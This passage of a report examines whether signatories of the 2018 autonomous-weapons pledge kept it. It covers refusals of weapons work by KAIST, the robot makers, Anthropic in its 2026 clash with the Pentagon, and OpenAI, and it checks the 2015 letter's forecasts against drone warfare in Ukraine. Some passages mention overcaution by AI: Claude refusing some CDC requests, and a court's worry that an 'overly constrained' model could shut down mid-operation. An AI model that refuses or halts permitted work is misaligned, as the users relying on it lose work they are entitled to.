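It is harder to tell whether signatories who work for companies with military customers have stayed out of weapons work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, left Google in 2022 and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI products. In April 2025 an employee interrupted his speech at Microsoft's 50th anniversary to accuse the company of supplying AI to the Israeli military. He told her he heard her protest. The next month Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to target or harm people in Gaza, but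 acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

Suleyman does not run Microsoft, and his work on consumer products is only distantly related to weapons, so he bears less responsibility than an executive whose division supplies the military directly. But his promise covered support as well as participation, and he has not publicly explained what he thinks counts as support at a company with large military contracts.

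Anca Dragan was a Berkeley professor when she signed, and later joined DeepMind to lead its AI safety work. Making a model safer isn't weapons work, even if the Pentagon buys the model. But Google's classified contract obliges the company to help adjust safety settings when the government asks. If safety staff knowingly made such a change for a weapon that chose human targets, they would be supporting that weapon on the middle reading. Nobody has reported that this has happened, or that Dragan had any part in the contract.

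Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, helped lead the development of Gemini. Whether he broke his promise therefore depends on whether an autonomous weapon has used the model, which has not been proven. The case against DeepMind depends on the same point.

| Signatory | What happened after signing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clearpath Robotics | Kept military customers; Rockwell Automation bought it in 2023 | Sold; no known breach |
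| Element AI | ServiceNow agreed to buy it in 2020 | Sold and absorbed |
| Snips | Sonos bought it in 2019 | Sold |
| Satalia | WPP bought it in 2021 | Sold |
| Sentient Technologies | Sold its technology in 2019 | Closed |
| University College London | Continued to take some defence research money | Cannot be judged |
| European Association for Artificial Intelligence | Continued as a learned body | Kept; little temptation |
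| Article 36 | Continued to campaign | Kept; no temptation |
| Elon Musk | His companies reportedly entered the drone-swarm contest | Drifted; breach unproven |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Joined Microsoft, which has military customers | Cannot be judged |
| Jeff Dean | Helped lead work on Gemini; left Google in 2026 | Cannot be judged |
| Anca Dragan | Led safety work at DeepMind | Cannot be judged |
| Yoshua Bengio | Worked on AI safety | Kept, as far as is known |
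| Stuart Russell | Campaigned for a treaty | Kept, as far as is known |
| Toby Walsh | Campaigned for a ban | Kept, as far as is known |

### Why there is no compliance rate

Any percentage drawn from the table would depend almost entirely on how one counted. Nobody has proved that any of the 15 built a weapon that kills without human authorisation, so the sample has no known breach if only that counts as one. Counting only the signatories that clearly had a chance to do weapons work and clearly refused it would leave, at most, Clearpath.

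Nobody audits the list of signatories, and the Future of Life Institute's page has no way to record that a company has been sold or has changed its policy. The number of organisations is also uncertain, because Neuron Soundware and Rushboard Technologies each appear twice, one entry reads "founder" and another reads "Journal". An auditor would first have to establish who signed before checking whether they kept the pledge.

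Most of the organisations also had little opportunity to break the pledge. The list includes the Sisters of St. Francis, a student branch of Amnesty in Liverpool, a solar energy company and a firm of architects. A defence ministry is unlikely to ask any of them to build an autonomous weapon. If 20 of 260 organisations were asked and ten accepted, the compliance rate for the whole list would be 96 per cent, but only half of those asked would have kept their word. The rate among those asked is the better guide to how far a promise can be relied on, and calculating it requires knowing which organisations were asked.

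Companies rarely publish the offers they decline. A firm may also turn down a contract because it lacks the staff or thinks the price too low, in which case it complies with the pledge but isn't influenced by it. The reasons can be hard to establish. Google officially attributed its withdrawal from the drone contest to resources, but ethics came up in internal records. An auditor who saw only the official explanation would have classed the withdrawal as an ordinary business decision.

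Secrecy makes it even harder to tell whether signatories kept the pledge. An engineer with a security clearance could break it for years without anyone outside the project finding out, or could refuse a classified project because of it and be forbidden to say so.

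## Which refusals to do weapons work held, and why?

Few signatories of the 2018 pledge are known to have been offered weapons work, so cases outside the pledge are a better guide to what makes a refusal last. In 2018 foreign researchers threatened to boycott a South Korean university until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons. In 2022 six robot makers promised not to arm their machines. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes, while OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms with some limits. On the whole, these outsiders behaved no worse than the signatories, which suggests that signing the pledge did not make a large difference.

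### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university of science and technology, opened a research centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to local news reports cited by Fortune (2018), the centre would produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. The choice of Hanwha added to the alarm because researchers said it had developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot.

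Toby Walsh began asking KAIST in early March what the centre was working on. When he received no assurance, he organised the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). In it, researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, said they would boycott every part of the university until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it, the Future of Life Institute (2018) reported.

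The researchers had planned to release the letter on 4 April, five days before governments met in Geneva. KAIST denied the accusations as soon as a reporter asked about them. Shin said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* quotes a statement in which KAIST also ruled out any research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh at first thought this left "some questions unanswered". He consulted the other signatories, and within days they accepted the university's guarantees and called off the boycott, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports.

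The public threat won a promise within days, after about a month of private questions had failed to, but it won nothing more. The researchers had not asked for access to the laboratory, and no outside inspection has come to light. Nor had they asked KAIST to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine, and he doubted that people could keep meaningful control of one on an underwater mission, according to IFLScience. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so operators often cannot communicate with a submerged vessel to authorise its actions. KAIST could have continued work on the submarine and maintained that a human was in control, because there was no agreed definition of meaningful human control.

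The threat probably worked because the 50 professors had little to lose by boycotting KAIST, which, as a research university, depends on foreign visitors, joint papers and its reputation. Hanwha, an arms company, would have had much less to lose from the same boycott.

### The robot makers' letter

On 6 October 2022 Boston Dynamics, maker of the four-legged robot Spot, published an open letter with five other companies. Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) lists the others as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company that makes inexpensive robot dogs. The six companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so.

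The companies' promise is broader than the 2018 pledge in one respect, because it covers remote-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones. Fortune (2022) reported that the companies were worried about weapons on machines that anyone can buy and that can get into places where people live and work. An armed robot is as dangerous when a gunman steers it as when software does. But the promise applies only to the companies' own general-purpose products. According to the summary of the letter in Liarokapis (2022), *Not Weaponizing Robots*, the signatories did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves, and they promised only to try to keep customers from weaponizing their robots. They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse and other robot makers to make the same promise, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter*.

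There is no public evidence that any of the six companies has itself put a weapon on a robot, but keeping customers from doing so was harder. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers in a joint exercise with Cambodia using a robot dog that carried an automatic rifle and also appeared to be a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the Chinese army.

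That may well be true, since its smaller robots cost a few thousand dollars and an army can buy them through a dealer. Not every armed robot dog from China is Unitree's. Less than two months after the letter, Michigan Tech (2022) noted that an unnamed Chinese company had mounted a machine gun on a robot dog that a drone could deliver. Whether Unitree has broken its promise depends on what it did after seeing the footage. To stop its customers from arming its robots, it could have traced the serial number, cut off spare parts and updates, or dropped the dealer. If it did any of this, it has not made it widely known. Boston Dynamics sells far fewer and far more expensive machines, mainly to businesses and public agencies, so it is more likely to know who its customers are.

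Buyers who wanted an armed robot dog could still turn to other companies. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign the letter, had displayed one with a rifle at a US Army trade show in October 2021. The Army later tested one of the company's robots with a gun turret in the Middle East.

### What Anthropic refused

Much more is public about Anthropic's refusal, because a federal judge described the negotiations in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The Pentagon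 gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

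The company's reasons for its two refusals differ. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected in principle to mass domestic surveillance, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He had no such objection to autonomous weapons. He described the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and the guardrails they would need do not exist yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

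Anthropic refused, for now, to supply fully autonomous weapons. Unlike the signatories of the 2018 pledge, it could let a machine decide to take a life once the machine is good enough, without contradicting itself. The research it offered to do would arguably have breached the pledge. Its refusal cost more than any of the others, but may not last long if models keep improving as quickly as they have lately.

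Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

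At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then made the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A formal letter came on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

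More than a hundred alarmed corporate customers contacted Anthropic, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers responded that the company's valuation had risen. The judge attributed the increase to her order suspending the penalties.

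### Who should decide what is lawful

Pentagon officials denied that the dispute was about killer robots. Their chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in conducting mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The department wanted the right to use Anthropic's technology for any lawful purpose. Hegseth said that without this right, Anthropic was seizing "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives".

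This argument has some force. Voters can replace a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but neither has much say over a company's terms of service. People who like Anthropic's two limits might not like the next supplier's, which could forbid helping an ally under attack. There was also a practical worry that a commander under fire might not be able to wait for an exception to a red line. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed one. Officials also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Thayer (2026) made the general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports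 the administration. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, he argued, but a supplier of critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's lawyer answered that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had said much the same in February, when he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The court found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon was running it. The two limits were conditions of sale, and the company had no technical way to enforce them. That weakens the charge that it wanted a veto, but it also means that Anthropic might never have learned of a violation.

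The principle that elected officials should decide how to fight justifies the Pentagon in dropping a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and Anthropic never disputed this. It is much harder to use that principle to justify ordering an Army boot supplier to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws for his designations. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. In his memorandum,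 Michael had attributed the rise in risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin struck down one of the designations, along with the ban across the federal government and the order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

But the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other designation, refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case went on. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that the judges traced the designation to Anthropic's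 refusal. On 25 September they upheld it two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation a reasonable response to the refusal, rejected the claim of retaliation, and worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down in the middle of an operation.

The courts thus disagree about whether the government acted because of what Anthropic said, which would be punishing speech, or because of what Anthropic would not sell, which would be a procurement decision of the kind judges usually defer to. The evidence partly supports both views. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, which favours Lin's view, but the Pentagon had not previously insisted on their removal.

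On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. No decision had become public by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling protects its business with other agencies and its unrelated work with contractors. The break was never complete, since the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new model Mythos in April, according to news reports that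 Lin cited.

Anthropic has kept its two limits throughout, but it could not say whether the Pentagon complied with them while using Claude.

### OpenAI's course

OpenAI started with a much wider restriction: until January 2024, its usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. That month it deleted the general ban but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. In December 2024, less than a year after dropping the ban, it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril to improve defences against drones. A signatory of the 2018 pledge could also have done this work, because the pledge does not cover defences against other weapons.

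Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

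OpenAI's first two red lines are nearly the same as the limits for which the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic, but the two companies tried to secure them differently. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude the two uses. The contract language published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI relies more on technical arrangements. It runs its models only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety software and says it can check that nobody crosses the red lines. It does not put them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone.

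These arrangements have an advantage over Anthropic's, since a company that runs the servers may notice what a customer is doing. But cloud-only deployment does not rule out autonomous weapons, because a model on a distant server can still choose a drone's targets. The blogger drew337494 points out in *Perfectly Transparent* that the contract refers to a Pentagon directive which requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but does not forbid them. OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power such weapons under the agreement. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer. The safeguards will be tested if the Pentagon asks for a lawful use that crosses a red line, but the public may not hear about it because the work is classified.

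### Comparing the cases

Some refusals last, possibly because they concern a specific act, outsiders can see a breach, someone can punish a breach, little money is at stake, or there is no rival to take the work.

| Case | Specific act refused | Visible breach | Someone able to punish a breach | Money at stake | Could a rival take the work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | Yes: autonomous weapons at one centre | Hardly | Yes: foreign researchers | Research funds, amount unclear | Yes | Promise given, never publicly checked |
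| Robot makers, 2022 | Yes: arming their own robots | Partly: video shows the robot but not who armed it | Weakly: customers and the press | Possible military sales | Yes | No known breach by the makers; buyers appear to have armed some robots |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes: a contract without two limits | Yes for signing, no for later use | Perhaps staff and customers; the government punished the refusal | Up to $200 million, then billions | Yes | Held |
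| OpenAI's general ban, to 2024 | No: all military use | Yes: the policy was public | Hardly anyone | A growing defence market | Yes | Dropped |
| OpenAI's limits, 2026 | Yes: directing autonomous weapons, among others | No: the work is classified | OpenAI itself, if it finds a misuse | Classified defence business | Yes | Too early to judge |

A rival could have taken the work in every case, so that can't explain why some refusals held and others didn't. Money doesn't explain it well either, because Anthropic had the most to lose and its refusal held. The original agreement was small for a company of Anthropic's size, which may have made its first refusal easier, but Hegseth had told Amodei about the larger penalties before Amodei gave his final answer.

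Having a specific request to refuse looks more important. Anthropic had a draft contract with two disputed limits and a Friday afternoon deadline, and everyone who followed the news would have known if it had given in. KAIST had to answer a question about one laboratory. OpenAI, by contrast, could delete a general policy whenever it chose, as Google did with its list of banned applications a year later, and neither company had to tell a particular person that it was breaking its word.

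Public attention alone is probably not enough to make a refusal hold. Reporters noticed OpenAI's deletion within days, and little happened to the company. KAIST, by contrast, faced people who could hurt it, as did Google in 2018, when its employees forced it out of Project Maven. Fear of the Pentagon, the most powerful party involved, cannot explain why Anthropic kept to its position, because the Pentagon was punishing it for refusing. Anthropic may have feared losing staff and customers who had chosen it for its caution, or its leaders may have meant what they said. The company said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

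These cases suggest that a company's conduct is better predicted by whether it faced a definite request, and who was watching, than by whether it had signed the 2018 pledge. Google, whose laboratory DeepMind had signed, accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use. Anthropic, founded three years after the pledge, had not signed it but refused the demand. Among the robot makers, Clearpath had signed and Boston Dynamics had not, and there is no sign that either has armed a robot.

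That is a hypothesis, and a handful of cases cannot prove it, especially when the companies differ in so many other ways. Google is far larger and older than Anthropic, its founders no longer run it, and it signed only after the government had punished Anthropic. The table also includes only publicly known cases, so it leaves out any firm that quietly turned down or accepted a weapons contract.

Even a refusal that holds may not stop the buyer from finding another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that there were plenty of other vendors, and three days later he had a deal with one of them.

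## Did the weapons arrive as the letter predicted?

By the end of 2026, Russia had apparently used drones that chose their own final targets, Ukraine was testing similar ones, and the United States was setting up a military command for autonomous warfare. The signatories of the 2015 letter were right about the technology and largely right about the arms race. But autonomous weapons are still uncommon, and there is no confirmed case of a terrorist group using one. The signatories gave only a loose timescale for when the weapons would be feasible and none for their other forecasts, so evidence can show at most that those forecasts haven't come true yet.

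| Forecast in the 2015 letter | Situation in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons are feasible "within years, not decades" | Russia appears to have used one in July 2026 | Borne out |
| An arms race will follow if any major military power pushes ahead | Russia, Ukraine and the United States cite each other's progress as they speed up | Largely borne out |
| The weapons will be cheap and as common as Kalashnikovs | The parts are cheap, but confirmed uses are few | Partly borne out |
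| Terrorists and assassins will use them | Both have used weapons that people control remotely | Not yet, as far as is known |
| AI weapons could cause a public backlash against AI | People object to AI mostly for other reasons | Not yet |

### Feasible within years

Some weapons met the definition long before the letter. In the 1980s Israel developed the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone that Scharre counts as autonomous, and in the 1990s sold it to China. The Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in a Red Cross collection. It needs that long because air-defence crews often switch off their radars to avoid attack.

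A fairly simple receiver can find a radar by its signal. Soldiers and trucks emit nothing so distinctive, so a weapon that targets them has to recognise them by sight, as the armed quadcopters in the letter's example would. The fair test of the forecast is therefore whether weapons that find their targets by camera have appeared.

In 2021 several publications reported that such a weapon might already have hunted people in Libya. Their source was the UN report *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which covers an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020 in which forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish help, routed troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its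 target, and either a person or its own machine vision can steer it. According to the panel, the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The panel's account does not establish an autonomous killing. The word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or remotely piloted drones made any particular attack. The panel described how the weapons were set up but did not say whether an operator was steering them that day. It did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and its phrase "significant casualties" seems, in context, to refer to Haftar's anti-aircraft missile systems. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

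Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported the manufacturer's denial, although the company had advertised machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 steering itself looks the same as one steered by a person. The question will probably stay open unless someone who was there explains how the drone was used.

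### Who picks the target in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is much better. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones each need three to six people to hit a single target, including a pilot, someone watching for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. The drones also need a constant link to the pilot, and jamming, hills or distance can break a radio link.

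Both armies have responded with software that lets the pilot lock onto a target on the video screen, after which the drone steers itself for the last stretch even if the link fails. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Bondar estimated that self-guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Neither army has published the strike records that could confirm this.

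The available figures are for weapons ordered, not weapons used. In July 2025 Auterion, the contractor from the Pentagon's swarm experiment, announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That is a large order, but according to CSIS Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, so the kits would have run out quickly if every drone had carried one.

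The Pentagon classes such a drone as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous because a person chose the target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon also has a category for supervised weapons, which select their own targets while an operator watches and can stop them. The table describes two drones sent to attack a truck on a supply road.

| Stage | Pilot picks, drone finishes | Drone also picks |
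|---|---|---|
| Before launch | **Human:** a commander chooses the stretch of road | **Human:** operators choose the stretch of road and the kind of target |
| Flight | **Human:** the pilot steers by video | Machine: software compares the ground with stored images |
| Search | **Human:** the pilot sees a truck and judges whether it is military | Machine: software looks for shapes it has learned |
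| Choice of target | **Human:** the commander approves and the pilot locks on | Machine: software picks a match |
| Last stretch | Machine: the drone steers itself | Machine: the drone steers itself |
| Last chance to call it off | While the link works | Before launch |

The two drones could be almost identical, with the same camera, computer and explosive, and even the same software for recognising trucks. But only the first has a pilot who looks at the truck before the drone is committed to hitting it, and who therefore has a chance to notice if it is an ambulance.

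In practice the line is less clear than the table suggests. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, a reporter for Radio Svoboda, that the operator may not see the target when the AI spots it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. An operator who accepts every square has formally picked each target, but the software has done most of the choosing, and Moyes would not call that meaningful control.

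### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that no pilot had guided it. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation, operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely a propane tank. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

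The investigators had three main clues: the drones had no antennas, they carried small Nvidia computers, and the software on those computers showed which objects the drones had been trained to recognise. The computer proves little alone, since a drone also needs one when a pilot locks it onto a target. The missing antenna is better evidence because it rules out a pilot, but the drone could still have been flying to fixed coordinates. Only the software rules that out, and the people who examined it were on the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the Russian tests, and Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out.

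The account is probably right, but it describes limited autonomy. A person chose the gas station, and the drone chose what to hit there. By Scharre's reasoning about the missile that hunts for a tank, someone who confines a weapon to a single gas station has chosen nearly everything. Russian operators also decided to attack a civilian site. The drone's autonomy may have caused it to miss, as The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

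Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, say that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement makes sense if full autonomy means that a drone, given only a general goal, can plan a route, find a target and decide how to strike it. A weapon that selects its target by camera is enough to meet the 2015 forecast. Such a weapon was feasible at most 11 years after the letter, which fits "years, not decades".

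### An arms race, mostly

Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said his country was testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests were known by August. Both governments have a strong motive to develop such weapons, because pilots have become prime targets and jamming defeats ordinary drones. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

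The United States has far less experience of this kind of combat, but it is spending heavily. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then asked for about $54 billion for the following fiscal year, some 240 times as much. The request covers both autonomous systems and unmanned systems that people will still control. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth also put drone programmes under a single manager in July 2026.

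On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, more than for any one type of drone. The command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. It may not have to wait for Congress, because its planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no law passed (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

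The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has never banned them. The Department of Defense first issued the policy in 2012 and updated it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if the need is urgent. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

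The NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines and allows weapons with no operator in the loop.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The quotation comes from the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who fears weaker safeguards. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

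The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the review process into law, require ways for operators to supervise and stop the weapons, and create a register of failures and near misses. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

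China is harder to assess. In September 2025 its army paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and large underwater drones through Beijing, but a parade doesn't show how a vehicle chooses its targets. China has said it supports a ban on using autonomous weapons, but it defined the ban very narrowly, and the ban would still allow China to develop them.

American officials have said they may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do, and Bondar and Mande argue that the United States must start experimenting because Russia is learning from every engagement. When each side treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry, "arms race" is a fair description. Jamming and the loss of pilots in a long war seem to have done more to start the race than a major power pushing ahead and others following, as the signatories had imagined. Much of the race is also still about ordinary drones,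 so the forecast has largely, but not entirely, come true.

### Cheap but not yet common

The signatories were right that the weapons would be cheap. The Nvidia computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but resellers do. Software costs almost nothing to copy once someone has trained it, so in that respect autonomous drones could spread faster than rifles.

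An autonomous drone is also harder to use than a rifle. The Zaporizhzhia drones needed images of the local terrain and software trained on a particular kind of target, and some failed to explode. The Snake Island Institute judged in August 2025 that human operators still mainly controlled Russian and Ukrainian systems, despite their makers' claims.

In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday in November 2026, activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in select instances but had not been widely rolled out. Activists who want a ban have reason to publicise such weapons, so their admission that few are in use is credible. But they can count only the cases that come to light. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia computer because it was not encrypted, and a more careful army would leave less evidence. The true number of uses is probably higher than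 the known one, though a rollout across hundreds of thousands of drones a month would be hard to hide. The activists' statement also depends on not counting drones that finish an attack after a pilot has picked the target, which are already in wide use.

Reports from other wars provide little certain evidence. Azerbaijan used Israeli Harop loitering munitions against Armenian forces in 2020. A Harop can home in on radars or strike a target that an operator selects, and public accounts rarely establish which happened. Drones have killed many civilians in Sudan, but there is little public evidence of how the drones found their targets.

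NOTUS reported that Anthropic's model Claude helped the US military organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Software that proposes targets for people to approve is not usually defined as an autonomous weapon. Many officers can check proposals at once, but the faster the proposals come, the less time there is to check each one. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon's definition to cover targeting software once it can select and engage targets without an operator.

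### Assassins, terrorists and the public

Armed groups and assassins have adopted remote weapons. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 attackers flew explosive drones at a parade where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. The case closest to the letter's forecast is the 2020 killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The New York Times reported that Israeli agents shot him with a satellite-controlled machine gun that used AI to correct for the signal delay and the gun's movement, though a person still identified him and fired.

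These attackers had little need for autonomy. A terrorist with an unjammed radio link can steer a drone by hand, and an assassin wants to be sure of hitting the right person. Autonomy becomes more useful to attackers as police and bodyguards acquire jammers, or when the aim is to kill many people at once. The forecast could therefore still come true, and the low price of the parts makes that more likely.

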